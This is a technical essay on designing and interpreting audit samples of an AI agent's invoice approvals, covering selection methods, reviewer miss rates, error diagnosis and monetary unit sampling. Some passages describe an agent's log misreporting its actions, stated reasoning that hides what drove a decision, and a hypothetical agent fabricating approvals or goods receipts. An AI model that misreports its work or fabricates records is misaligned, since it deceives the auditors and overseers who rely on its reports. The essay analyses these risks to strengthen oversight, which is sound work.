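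An auditor can look for error-prone types of transaction by analysing the full list before sampling. In the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), the PCAOB explains that an auditor who analyses every revenue transaction may find new risks in sales to a particular customer or in a particular location. For invoices, the auditor could compare how often the agent refers an invoice to a person, or how often staff later correct it, by supplier, file format, language and number of pages. This analysis can reveal only types that correspond to something in the data, so if the agent misreads a particular phrase in a discount clause and no field records the phrase, the analysis will not find the problem.

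The other way is to learn from the deviations found. IAASA's standard suggests that when many deviations share a feature, such as the type of transaction or the period, the auditor may identify every item with that feature and extend the testing to those items. An auditor who has chosen particular groups to test therefore still has good reason to draw a random sample from the whole population, since it gives every type of transaction, suspected or not, some chance of selection.

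### Picking the items

Within each group, the auditor can select items using random numbers or systematically, for example by taking every 2,000th invoice after a random start. Systematic selection spreads the sample evenly over the year, which helps slightly if the error rate changes with time. IAASA warns auditors to check that the interval doesn't match a pattern in the list.

An agent can create such a pattern. Suppose it processes invoices in batches of 500 and mishandles the last 25 of each batch, perhaps because it loses track of its instructions in a long session. The deviation rate is 5%. A systematic sample of 60 that takes every 2,000th invoice always selects the same position in a batch, because 2,000 is a multiple of 500. The sample therefore has a 95% chance of containing no deviations and a 5% chance of containing only deviations. Random selection avoids this problem. The PCAOB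 also accepts systematic selection with more than one random start, which reduces it.

Block selection wastes much of the sample when neighbouring items are alike, so IAASA advises against it. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate.

Suppose the auditor picks six days at random and examines ten invoices from each. Each invoice counts as 1 if it contains a deviation and 0 if not, and this count has variance v. If invoices from the same day were unrelated, the variance of a day's total would be 10v. If any two have correlation ρ, each invoice also adds ρv for each of the other nine, so the variance becomes 10v × (1 + 9ρ). For blocks of m items, the correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is called the design effect.

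If an auditor draws 60 invoices in blocks of ten (m = 10) and errors within a block have a correlation of 0.3 (ρ = 0.3), the design effect is 3.7, and the sample provides about as much information as 16 independent invoices. If all 60 were clean, the upper deviation limit would be roughly 17%, compared with 4.9% for an ordinary random sample of 60. To match that random sample, the auditor would need about 222 invoices in blocks of ten.

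The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, because the true ρ depends on how the agent fails. In case A, where days differ only in whether they come before or after the update, ρ is about 0.08, and 60 invoices in blocks of ten provide about as much information as 35 selected at random. If an agent gets everything wrong on some days and nothing wrong on others, ρ is 1, and the 60 invoices provide only as much information as six. A company could estimate ρ from its log of corrections, but it is easier to select invoices at random, which takes almost no extra work with an electronic list.

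### People drift too

These problems are arguably not new. Clerks get tired, leave, and struggle with unusual invoices, and auditors have sampled their work for decades. GAO's manual lists changes in key staff, seasonal swings in volume and human error among the causes of deviations. The roll-forward rules exist because controls that people run can also get worse after an interim test.

The same methods do apply to clerks and AI agents, but a single change can affect more of the work when one model handles all of it. Suppose ten clerks share 10,000 invoices a month equally, and each mishandles 0.5% of them. If one clerk's error rate rises to 12% in November, the department's rate rises only to 1.65%, so the interim result still describes most of the department's work. If one model handles every invoice, the same decline raises the department's rate to 12%.

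Suppose the agent and each of the ten clerks independently have a 10% chance of such a decline in any year. Over many years, the clerks and the agent would make about the same number of errors. But the chance that all ten clerks decline in the same year is one in ten billion, while the chance that the agent's whole output declines is one in ten. An interim test is therefore much weaker evidence about December for the agent than for the clerks, even if both have the same record up to September.

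COSO's guidance on generative AI also warns that models, prompts and data change often, "sometimes without notice", and that automation scales up errors as readily as quality, according to a summary by UWCISA (2026), a research centre on information systems assurance at the University of Waterloo. This warning is a judgment about how the technology works and does not measure how often such changes do harm.

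People can also cause errors that affect every invoice at once, as when a manager gives all ten clerks the wrong rule about freight charges or a programmer introduces a bug into a fixed program. But the company's controls over program changes apply to its own programmers, not to an AI vendor.

The agent is easier to audit than a clerk in one respect, though, because a model update has an exact date. An auditor with a good log can sample invoices from before and after the update, whereas nobody records the day a clerk stops opening the purchase orders.

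## Examining the sampled items and interpreting the errors found

After drawing the sample, the auditor must decide whether the agent handled each invoice correctly. The 60-item calculation assumes that the auditor makes every decision correctly. It also counts every deviation equally, although some errors happen once and others recur on every similar invoice. Both simplifications cause more problems when testing an agent than when testing a clerk.

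### Checking the outcome, the steps or the whole match

The auditor can check an invoice by comparing the amount, supplier and currency that the agent recorded with the source documents. The auditor can also look in the log for evidence that the agent performed each required step, or re-perform the match from the original documents. The table applies each method to four faulty approvals.

| Fault | Comparing the recorded details with the documents | Looking for each step in the log | Re-performing the match |
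|---|---|---|---|
| The agent approved an invoice with no goods receipt, though the goods had arrived | Not found | Found | Found |
| The agent read 1.250,00 euros as 1.25 | Found | Not found | Found |
| The supplier had two open orders at the same price, and the agent used the wrong one | Not found | Not found | Found |
| The agent logged a manager's approval that no manager gave | Not found | Not found | Found, if the auditor checks the approval system |

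Re-performance finds the most errors, which is consistent with its place at the top of the PCAOB's ranking of control tests. It is also quick for a simple match, since 60 invoices at two minutes each take two hours.

Three of the four faults leave the recorded amount correct. Because deviations can do this, the PCAOB expects misstatements to be rarer than deviations.

The auditor has to use the order and the receipt as they stood when the agent made its decision. If the warehouse recorded the delivery a day after the agent approved the invoice, an auditor who looks at the purchasing system later will find a receipt and wrongly pass the item.

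### Why rerunning the agent is not re-performance

Re-performance has to be independent, so it is not enough to run the sampled invoices through the agent again and count any changed answer as a deviation. If the second answer differs from the first, the auditor knows that one of them is wrong but not which, and even matching answers may both be wrong.

One question in *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents on building financial spreadsheets, asked for the cash-flow movement in a company's share capital and additional paid-in capital. The correct answer was 26.4 million, but seven agents misread the question and reported the balance, 933.6 million. An auditor who took their agreement as confirmation would have accepted a figure about 35 times the correct one.

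The same problem arises when one agent runs twice. After failing an audit task once, Claude Opus 5.5 had about a 70% chance of failing it again. If an invoice agent repeated its errors that often, comparing two runs would reveal only about 30% of its deviations.

A person is a better check on the agent's work. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) points out that a human who re-performs a check shares none of the agent's technical components, such as its model and tools. Both can still misread an invoice that is hard for anyone to read.

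### What the log has to contain

Re-performing a match months later requires a log with four kinds of record:

- the invoice file as it arrived, not only the figures the agent extracted from it
- the order and receipt data that the agent retrieved, as they stood at that moment
- the versions of the model, prompt, settings and tools
- the actions the agent took in the company's systems, with their times

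The auditor also needs to know who could have altered these records, and Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence on that basis. The weakest evidence is the agent's own account of its work. Logs that the AI provider controls are stronger because the agent can't change them, although the provider can. Records are stronger still if an outside party holds a digital fingerprint of them, which exposes later tampering. The strongest evidence is records from protected hardware that certifies which software produced them.

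An agent's account of what it did can be false. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people use an agent that operates a web browser. In one case, the log listed three items added to a shopping cart, and the user believed it, but the cart contained only two. For invoices, the auditor can avoid this problem by using the payment system's records of the agent's actions, provided the agent can't edit them.

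A record that nobody has altered may still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a project that recorded the contents of 3,413 web addresses and excluded 82 because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those, reading had stopped at exactly the tool's size limit. A fingerprint of such a record would be valid but would cover only the beginning of the page. An agent that reads one page of a two-page invoice could leave the same kind of record, so the log should also show whether it read the whole file.

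### Whether the agent's stated reasons are evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a company may keep this text in the log. Research on language models suggests that an auditor would be wrong to treat it as proof of what the agent did. For example, the agent may have written "price within 2% of order, receipt present, approve" without comparing the prices.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises experiments in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) put a hint about the answer into the prompt. The models frequently relied on the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. This reasoning can look quite normal. In an example from *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a misleading hint changes the model's answer, but its reasoning contains no sign of the hint's influence.

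More encouragingly, Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that stated reasoning tends to be accurate when the model needs it to perform well, according to *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. However, Boppana and colleagues found in 2026 that models often keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. An ordinary invoice match is easy for a current model, so it may well settle on an answer before it writes out its reasons, though that is a guess from research on other tasks. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that the accuracy of stated reasoning depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning structure. So an auditor who has found an agent's reasons reliable under one model version can't assume they will be reliable under the next.

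Suppose an invoice includes the note "pre-approved by finance director", and the agent approves it, giving the price as the reason. The auditor can check that reason with a test described in *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent. The test alters the factor the model called decisive and checks whether its behaviour changes. Here the auditor would raise the price to 10% above the order and leave the note in place. If the agent still approves the invoice, the price did not decide the approval.

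*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that a fluent rationale may contain unsupported claims and recommends verifying sources separately. An agent's explanation is closest to a clerk's answer to an auditor's question, which is weak evidence but can help the auditor decide where to look.

### How many errors reviewers miss

Nonsampling risk is the risk that auditors reach a wrong conclusion for a reason other than their choice of items. In AS 2315, the PCAOB includes the risk that an auditor fails to recognise a misstatement in a document they examine, which could happen even if they examined every document. Under the standard's current wording, adequate planning, supervision and proper conduct of the firm's practice can reduce nonsampling risk "to a negligible level". An amended version of that paragraph takes effect on 15 December 2026, along with the PCAOB's new standard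 on audit firms' quality control.

Experiments suggest that "negligible" is optimistic. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 813 human resources and finance managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. Finance managers reviewed budgets, and human resources managers reviewed job descriptions. Among managers told that an AI tool had written the drafts, those whose companies had no AI agents on their organisation charts caught 42% of the errors. Only 71% of the passages they flagged were real errors.

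Managers who thought a human employee had written the same drafts caught about as many errors, so trust or distrust of AI doesn't explain the low figure. The label mattered only in companies that already list AI agents on their organisation charts. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports that managers in these companies identified 18% fewer errors when the researchers called the author an "AI employee" instead of an AI tool. A company that gives its invoice agent a name and a job title may be making its reviewers less careful.

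In a test closer to checking an agent's log, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a technology company whether the results of finished agent runs were correct. The participants recognised 39% of the wrong results when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The exact gap is unreliable because there were so few participants and the tasks differed between displays. The participants' reasons for accepting wrong results are more informative. They often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and an auditor reading a tidy list of completed steps could easily make the same mistake.

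In a later test with an improved display, people found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. They were also more confident when they missed an error.

There is less evidence from accounting itself. In a field study of accountants who used AI, Choi and Xie found that less experienced staff may rely on the AI even when its confidence is low, as quoted by CFO Dive. Senior accountants were more likely to step in in those cases, according to Stanford's business school. This matters because firms often give sample testing to junior staff.

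People also missed many errors before AI. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), 33 people found roughly half of the 97 errors in a set of spreadsheets. Re-performing an invoice match with the documents at hand is more structured than any of these tasks, so a careful auditor should do better but may still miss some errors.

Audit firms can control some of the causes. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI and were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra effort. If reviewers have to fill in a two-page form to record a deviation but only tick a box to record a pass, they will probably let more deviations through. Practice at the underlying work also helps. Carrasco (2016) found that junior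 auditors who had first prepared basic audit work themselves noticed more planted mechanical errors than those who had only reviewed. Access to the sources matters even for AI reviewers. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), one AI reviewer caught a third of planted wrong figures with one source lookup and all of them with nine.

### Correcting the sample for missed deviations

Suppose reviewers catch 70% of the deviations they examine. If the true deviation rate is 5%, each sampled invoice has a 0.05 × 0.7 = 3.5% chance of containing a deviation that the reviewer catches. The chance that n invoices all appear clean is 0.965^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 85. The auditor therefore needs 85 apparently clean items to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is no more than 5%, compared with 59 if reviewers caught every deviation.

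| Share of deviations that reviewers catch | Clean items needed to rule out a 5% rate | Upper limit from 60 clean items |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 4.9% |
| 90% | 66 | 5.4% |
| 70% | 85 | 7.0% |
| 42% | 142 | 11.6% |

Adding a second reviewer can also catch more errors. If two people each catch 70% of errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 91%, and the auditor needs 65 items. But that takes 130 reviews, so having one person review 85 items is less work. The two reviewers' misses are also unlikely to be fully independent. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) pooled the results of every possible group of three students, and the average group still left 19% of the errors uncorrected.

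The correction works only if the 70% applies to the errors this agent makes. Suppose reviewers spot every ordinary error but never notice that an invoice is in the wrong currency. In case B, they would catch only 235 of the 1,675 deviations (14%), and the agent's deviation rate would appear to be 0.2% instead of 1.4%. A trial of the reviewers that used only dollar invoices would not reveal this problem, because they would catch every error in it.

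False alarms also need correcting, and auditors correct most of them because they naturally recheck any invoice a reviewer has marked as a deviation. Nobody rechecks invoices marked clean unless the audit plan requires it. Rechecking only the reported deviations can therefore lower the measured deviation rate but never raise it.

### Finding the cause of a deviation

If a clerk approves one bad invoice in 60, the error may be due to a moment's inattention, but an agent's error is more likely to have a cause that is still present. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026), a study of costly spreadsheet mistakes, suggests that AI may reduce small slips but can also create systematic errors that recur.

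AS 2315 already requires auditors to consider the nature and cause of deviations as well as their number, including whether they result from carelessness or from misunderstood instructions. An auditor can do little more than ask a clerk what caused a deviation, but can run experiments on an agent to find out.

Suppose a random sample of 60 from case B contains one deviation, a yen invoice that the agent recorded in dollars. The log shows that the agent retrieved the right order, which was in yen, so the error was in how it read the invoice. The invoice has a ¥ sign but not the code JPY.

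The auditor next asks the company to rerun this invoice 20 times in a test system, with the saved data and the same model, prompt and settings. If the agent gets the invoice wrong every time, something about the invoice is causing the error. If the agent gets it wrong three times, the error is partly random. If every run is correct, the cause may have been temporary, such as a fault in the vendor's service. The auditor can't be sure, though, because 20 correct runs rule out only an error rate above 14% on that invoice, at 95% confidence.

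Suppose the agent gets the currency wrong all 20 times. The auditor then changes one feature of the invoice at a time. Changing the supplier or reducing the amount makes no difference, but when the auditor replaces the ¥ sign with JPY, the agent gets the currency right. The agent also gets the currency wrong on a euro invoice with only a € sign. The likely cause of the errors is a currency symbol without a three-letter code.

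The company can now search all 120,000 invoices for that condition, using the text of the original files and the currency in the supplier's record. If it finds 1,440 such invoices, and re-performance shows the same error on them, the auditor will have found the entire foreign-currency fault in case B from one sampled item. But the search finds only errors that fit the diagnosis. If the agent also misreads some invoices that do have a code, those will not appear in the results.

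### What the sample still supports

The original sample had one deviation, so the upper limit on the deviation rate is still 7.7% at 95% confidence, above the tolerable rate. The auditor might argue that the symbol-only invoices are a separate problem and that the other 59 items had no deviations, which is just enough to support a 5% limit for everything else.

This argument is unsound because the auditor chose the condition after seeing the error. With enough effort, an auditor can find a narrow condition that fits almost any single deviation and use it to justify excluding that deviation. If the true deviation rate is 5%, a sample of 60 has a 4.6% chance of containing no deviations but a 19% chance of containing at most one. An auditor who always explained away a single deviation would therefore accept a bad control about four times as often as planned.

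A sound alternative is to treat the symbol-only invoices as a failed group and draw a fresh random sample of 59 from the rest. If reviewers find no errors in those 59, and they reliably recognise errors, the auditor has the usual assurance about the remaining invoices.

ISA 530, the international standard on sampling, allows auditors to set aside some errors as anomalies. The FRC's UK version defines an anomaly as a deviation or misstatement that is "demonstrably not representative" of those in the population. Under the FRC text, this should arise only in "extremely rare circumstances", and the auditor must use additional procedures to obtain a high degree of certainty that the error doesn't affect the rest of the population. The PCAOB's AS 2315 has no equivalent exemption.

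The yen invoice fails this test because the auditor has shown that its cause affects 1,439 others. An error that appears in three of 20 reruns also fails, since the same randomness can affect any invoice. An error might be an anomaly if it occurred during a four-minute failure of the vendor's service. If the log shows that the agent processed three invoices in those minutes, the auditor can re-perform all three and check the year for similar failures. Auditors can rarely get such proof for a clerk's moment of inattention, so a good log could make an anomaly easier to establish for an agent than for a clerk.

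The PCAOB also distinguishes errors from irregularities, its older term for intentional wrongdoing, and ordinarily requires auditors to look more broadly when they find an irregularity. If an agent creates a goods receipt that was missing so that an invoice will pass the match, the auditor should respond as they would to an irregularity. It is debatable whether an agent can intend anything, but every other record it can edit is now in doubt.

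### Grading the deficiency

Under AS 2201, the auditor first considers how the deviations affect the risk associated with the control, the evidence still needed and the conclusion about whether the control works. Concluding that a control has failed generally takes less evidence than concluding that it works, and six errors in ten foreign-currency invoices are enough to conclude that it has failed. If the sample doesn't support the planned reliance on the control, AS 2315 also requires the auditor to reconsider the substantive tests.

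When a control doesn't work, the auditor has to grade the deficiency by severity. The least severe grade is an ordinary deficiency. A significant deficiency is serious enough to deserve the attention of those who oversee the company's financial reporting, and a material weakness is more serious than that. Under AS 2201, the grade depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a misstatement, and on how large that misstatement could be. The auditor doesn't have to quantify the probability.

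In case A, this year's accounts are probably safe, but the PCAOB tells auditors to consider the transaction volume expected in future periods as well as the current one. The agent would mishandle $7.2 million in a full year, and if more than about 42% of that were misstated, the misstated amount would exceed the tolerable misstatement. The auditor could therefore reasonably find a material weakness on 31 December.

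The size of a possible error also depends on its direction. The PCAOB notes that an overstatement is generally limited to the recorded amount, while an understatement can be larger. If an agent reads 1.250,00 euros as 1.25, the understatement is 999 times the recorded amount.

Another control may reduce a deficiency's severity, but only if it is precise enough to catch a material misstatement. The 1,440 mishandled foreign-currency invoices in case B total $7.2 million but average $5,000 each, so a manager who reviews only payments above $100,000 would miss nearly all of them. A monthly comparison of total foreign purchases with the budget might work better, since errors with one cause often push the total in the same direction. If a second agent on the same model makes that comparison, the auditor should test whether it misreads currencies too. Deficiencies that affect the same account can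 add up to a material weakness even when each is minor.

The PCAOB treats a material misstatement found by the auditor as an indicator of a material weakness if the company's own controls would not have detected it. It also asks auditors to consider what would satisfy "prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs" that the company records its transactions properly. Few finance chiefs would be satisfied with an agent that gets 60% of foreign-currency invoices wrong, even if its overall error rate is 1.4%.

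## Testing amounts of money as well as error rates

An agent that mishandles only 1.4% of invoices can still make the accounts materially wrong if those invoices are large. In case B, suppose the agent records each mishandled foreign-currency invoice at twice the correct amount, for example by booking a currency worth 50 US cents as dollars. Half the recorded value of those invoices is then wrong. Foreign-currency invoices make up 20% of the $60 million total, and the agent gets 60% of them wrong, so the overstatement is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × $60 million = $3.6 million. This is above the tolerable misstatement of $3 million. Doubling the 235 US-dollar invoices the agent mishandles would add only about $50,000.

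To find an error like this, the auditor has to test amounts. This means working out the correct amount for each sampled invoice from the supplier's documents and the exchange rate, comparing it with the recorded amount, and projecting the differences to the whole population. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor who examines every twentieth item and finds overstatements of $3,000 projects a total of $60,000. The auditor also has to allow for sampling risk, and some methods do this badly when errors are rare.

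### Why a clean random sample can give false certainty

Variables sampling estimates an amount of money. In one form, difference estimation, the auditor multiplies the average difference between recorded and correct amounts in the sample by the total number of invoices. The auditor then uses the normal distribution to calculate a margin for sampling risk from how much the differences vary within the sample.

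In case B, a random sample of 60 invoices contains no errors 43% of the time. Every difference in such a sample is zero, so the average difference and the estimated spread are also zero. The method then estimates the misstatement at $0, plus or minus $0, when it is really $3.6 million. The AICPA guide warns that this result is erroneous, because sampling risk exists unless the auditor examines every item.

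A single error changes the estimate substantially. If the sample of 60 invoices contains one mishandled foreign-currency invoice of average size, recorded at $5,000 instead of $2,500, the average difference is $2,500 ÷ 60, or about $42. Multiplied by 120,000 invoices, that gives an estimated total overstatement of $5 million. The standard error is also $5 million, so the upper limit at 95% confidence is 5 + 1.645 × 5, or about $13.2 million.

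If the only error in the sample is on a typical dollar invoice, the upper limit is about $1.1 million, and the auditor again accepts the accounts. Overall, the auditor accepts them about 48% of the time, although the method is supposed to limit that risk to 5%.

*Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a research review from the late 1980s, credits Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells with raising this problem in 1963. In 1973 Robert Kaplan traced it to the mixture of many correct items and a few wrong ones. In such a population, a sample with too few errors tends to produce both a low estimate and a small spread, so the estimate looks most precise when it is furthest below the true value.

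Neter and Loebbecke tested difference estimation in *Behavior of Major Statistical Estimators in Sampling Accounting Populations* (1975), using four populations built from real audit data. They drew 600 samples of 100 items from each. At an error rate of 1%, intervals that should have contained the correct total about 95% of the time did so at most 42% of the time in all four populations.

Larger samples make the upper limit on misstatement more reliable, but only slowly. Frost and Tamura simulated a population in which 1% of items were overstated. The true misstatement should have exceeded the upper limit 2.5% of the time, but it did so 65% of the time with samples of 50 and 14% of the time with samples of 800.

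The AICPA guide mentions a suggested minimum of 20 to 50 differences in the sample. In case B, the auditor would need to examine roughly 1,400 to 3,600 invoices to find that many. The auditor could instead estimate the total from the average correct amount, which gives a margin of error even when the sample contains no differences. But Neter and Loebbecke found that such estimates had typical errors of 18% to 36% of the total with samples of 100. On $60 million of invoices, that would be $11 million to $21 million, far too imprecise to test for a $3 million misstatement.

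### Selecting dollars instead of invoices

Stringer's solution became monetary unit sampling, which gives every dollar an equal chance of selection. The auditor examines the invoice containing each selected dollar, so a $5,000 invoice is 100 times as likely to be sampled as a $50 one. Four of the six large firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed emphasised statistical methods for testing amounts, and monetary unit sampling was the dominant method.

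The auditor sets the sample size for the misstatement that would be hardest to find. A $3 million overstatement affects the fewest dollars if it consists entirely of invoices for which the company owed nothing. Then 5% of the $60 million is wrong, and the chance that 60 randomly selected dollars all miss it is 0.95^60, or 4.6%. This is the same calculation as for 60 invoices and a 5% deviation rate, but with dollars as the items.

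In practice, auditors calculate the sampling interval by dividing the tolerable misstatement by a reliability factor, which is 3 for a 5% risk. The factor comes from the Poisson distribution. If a sample should contain three errors on average, the chance that it contains none is e^−3, or about 5%. Here the interval is $3 million ÷ 3 = $1 million, and $60 million ÷ $1 million gives 60 selections.

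The auditor picks a random starting point within the first million dollars, say $370,000, and adds up the invoices in order. The sample consists of the invoices containing dollar 370,000, dollar 1,370,000 and so on. Any invoice of $1 million or more is certain to be selected.

This method almost never misses the fault in case B. The mishandled foreign-currency invoices account for $7.2 million, or 12% of the dollars, so the auditor should find about seven of them. The chance of finding none is 0.88^60, or about one in 2,000.

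To project the misstatement, the auditor calculates the tainting, which is the share of each wrong invoice's recorded amount that is in error. Here it is 50%. Each selected dollar represents an interval of $1 million, so each error projects to $500,000, and seven errors project to $3.5 million. If those invoices were of average size, the errors the auditor found would total only $17,500. One expert surveyed by Christensen and colleagues said audit teams sometimes fail to project an error because it looks small.

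The upper limit is higher than the projection. With no errors, the limit would be three intervals, or $3 million. In the AICPA's table, the reliability factor rises from 3.00 with no errors to 4.75 for one and 6.30 for two, and the same Poisson calculation gives 13.15 for seven. Because each invoice is only half wrong, the auditor adds half the increase. The limit is then 3.00 + 0.5 × 10.15 = 8.075 intervals, or about $8.1 million, so the auditor can't accept the recorded total.

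This calculation, called the Stringer bound, tends to be cautious. According to *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, simulations strongly suggested that it gives at least the stated confidence but can greatly exaggerate the possible error, though nobody had proved the confidence claim in general. In case A, if the agent also doubled the amounts on the invoices it mishandled, the misstatement would be about $0.7 million, well within the limit. But 77% of samples would contain at least one error, and a single invoice with half its amount wrong raises the calculated upper limit on misstatement to about $3.9 million.

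An auditor who expects some misstatement should therefore plan a larger sample. The AICPA's method subtracts 1.6 times the expected misstatement from the tolerable amount before dividing by three. For case A, this reduces the interval to about $613,000 and increases the sample to 98 selections. (Value-weighted selection can also work one item at a time, as in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023).)

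Selecting by value helps most when large invoices are more likely to be wrong, a pattern that existed before AI. Neter, Johnson and Leitch found a median error rate of 2.4% by item but 4.0% by dollar in audits of the money customers owed. They used audits chosen for having many errors, so the gap between the two rates is more useful than the rates themselves.

### Sampling foreign-currency invoices separately

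The auditor can also reduce the margin of error by dividing the invoices into groups and estimating the misstatement in each. If group j has N_j invoices, the auditor examines n_j of them, and the differences in the group have variance S_j², the variance of the estimated total is:

Σ N_j² × (1 − n_j/N_j) × S_j² / n_j

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on auditing AI output, gives the same formula for the share of correct answers. A group adds most to the uncertainty when it is large, its errors vary widely, or the auditor examines few items from it.

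Suppose the auditor examines 30 foreign-currency invoices and 30 dollar invoices. If all the invoices within each group are the same size, the standard error of the estimated misstatement is about $0.6 million, compared with $4.2 million for an ungrouped random sample of 60. An ungrouped sample would need more than 3,000 invoices to be as precise as the grouped one. Real invoices vary in size, so the gain would be smaller but still large.

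The auditor gets this gain only by knowing before sampling that currency might matter. Grouping by the supplier's age would achieve almost nothing if old and new suppliers sent similar shares of foreign-currency invoices. Grouping by recorded amount requires less knowledge of the agent, since the amounts are already on the list, and would put many of the large foreign-currency invoices together. Monetary unit sampling does much the same thing automatically.

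Grouping doesn't fix difference estimation in the dollar group. A sample of 30 invoices from that group has a 94% chance of containing no errors, in which case the method again gives an estimate of zero misstatement with zero spread. In a study summarised in *Bibliography of Statistical Practice in Auditing*, Beck found that such grouping, called stratification, could not always be relied on to restore the stated confidence. Thirty clean invoices rule out only an error rate above about 9.5%. If the full amount of each wrong invoice were misstated, and those invoices were no larger than average, that rate would still allow a misstatement of $4.6 million in the $48 million of dollar invoices.

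The auditor could instead use monetary unit sampling for the dollar invoices, which takes 48 selections at the same $1 million interval. GAO's 2026 manual advises auditors to consult a sampling specialist when a test involves complex statistics, and a plan that combines methods this way probably does.

### Invoices recorded too low or not at all

Monetary unit sampling is much worse at detecting understatements than overstatements, because understating an amount also reduces its chance of selection. For example, if the agent reads an invoice for $1,250.00 as $1.25, the invoice's chance of selection falls from one in 800 to one in 800,000.

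About 2,400 such errors would understate the invoices by $3 million. The affected invoices would be recorded at only $3,000 in total, so a sample with a $1 million interval would have about a 0.3% chance of including any of them. An ordinary random sample of 60 invoices would have a 70% chance of including at least one, because the affected invoices make up 2% of the items.

The AICPA describes monetary unit sampling as designed mainly to detect overstatements, and advises auditors to consider a separate test if understatements are a significant concern. This limitation is serious in accounts payable. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* cites research by Ham, Losell and Smieliauskas, who found that errors in payables and purchases tended to be understatements.

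Credit notes, which reduce what the company owes, also need separate treatment. Auditors often remove negative amounts from the list before selecting dollars, so an invoice that the agent wrongly booked as a credit would have no chance of selection. The usual calculation assumes that no error exceeds the recorded amount, but if the agent books a $1,000 credit note as a $1,000 invoice, the error is $2,000.

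A sample of recorded invoices can't include any that the agent loses. If the agent fails to open some attachments and loses 600 invoices averaging $5,000, the records omit $3 million that the company owes.

The PCAOB's standard remedy is to sample from a source that includes the missing items, such as payments made after year-end, and check whether the company recorded each debt in the right period. But if the agent lost the invoice, the company may not have paid it yet. The auditor could instead start from the warehouse's delivery records and look for goods that arrived without a recorded invoice. That would still miss services, such as legal advice, which don't pass through a warehouse.

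### How a wrong conclusion about the control weakens the test of amounts

Auditors do less substantive testing when they believe the controls work, so a mistaken conclusion about an agent can also weaken the check that should catch its errors. An appendix to AS 2315 shows how, using a simple model:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

Audit risk (AR) is the chance that a material misstatement remains undetected after all the audit work. Inherent risk (IR) is the risk that such a misstatement would occur if there were no controls, and control risk (CR) is the risk that the controls would miss it. AP is the risk that analytical procedures, such as comparing this year's purchases with last year's, and other substantive tests would also miss it. TD is the risk the auditor accepts that the test of individual items will miss it. The PCAOB presents this as a planning aid, not a complete formula.

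Suppose the auditor wants an audit risk of 5% and sets both IR and AP at 1 because nothing else reduces the risk. If the auditor assesses control risk at 50%, TD can be 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 10%. If the agent's control actually does nothing, control risk is 100% and the audit risk is 10%, twice the target.

The table shows the results at different assessments when the control does nothing. The last column is the chance that monetary unit sampling misses every mishandled foreign-currency invoice in case B.

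| Assessed control risk | Accepted risk for the test (TD) | Dollars selected | Actual audit risk | Chance of missing case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 60 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 10% | 47 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 50% | 14 | 50% | 17% |

A moderate mistake about the control does little harm in case B because the agent's errors affect so many dollars. Relying heavily on the control is more dangerous. One firm told Christensen and colleagues that 30% confidence was enough for a test of amounts when inherent and control risk were low and analytical procedures were effective. At that level, the auditor needs only eight selections, which would miss the fault in case B 36% of the time.

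An auditor could easily make this mistake with an agent, because a low deviation rate doesn't necessarily mean low control risk. The deviation rate measures how often the agent mishandles an invoice, while control risk is the risk that the controls won't stop a material misstatement. When many clerks make unrelated errors, some overstate amounts and others understate them, so the errors partly cancel out. In case B, one fault pushes 1,440 invoices in the same direction. The agent handles 98.6% of invoices correctly but doesn't stop the $3.6 million error.

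The other parts of the model can fail along with the control. If the auditor assesses both CR and AP at 50%, TD can be 20%. But suppose the analytical procedure compares this year's foreign purchases with last year's, and the agent misread the currency last year too. The totals will look consistent, so the comparison will miss the same error the control missed, and the audit risk will be 20%.

The PCAOB's model also assumes that nonsampling risk is negligible. Suppose entirely wrong invoices total $3 million and reviewers catch only 70% of the wrong invoices they examine. A sample of 47 selections then has about a 19% chance of revealing none of them. If the control also does nothing, that is also the audit risk, almost four times the target.

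### Using one sample for both tests

The auditor already has the documents for each sampled invoice, so they can use the same sample to test both the control and the amount. Under AS 2315, the size of this dual-purpose sample should be the larger of the two sizes that the separate tests would need. The auditor then evaluates control deviations and misstatements separately, using the risk level set for each.

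For the company's invoices, both tests require about 60 items, but the auditor may not be able to use the same 60 for both. A random sample of invoices measures how often the match fails, but in case B it is weak evidence about amounts. A sample of dollars is good at finding large overstatements, but it measures the share of money that went through a failed match rather than the share of invoices. In case B, those shares are 12% and 1.4%.

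The PCAOB allows auditors to evaluate deviations by their rate or by the monetary amount of the transactions involved. The monetary measure is often more useful for an agent whose errors might cluster on large invoices. At a tolerable rate of 5%, the agent in case B would pass a test based on the share of invoices but fail one based on the share of dollars.

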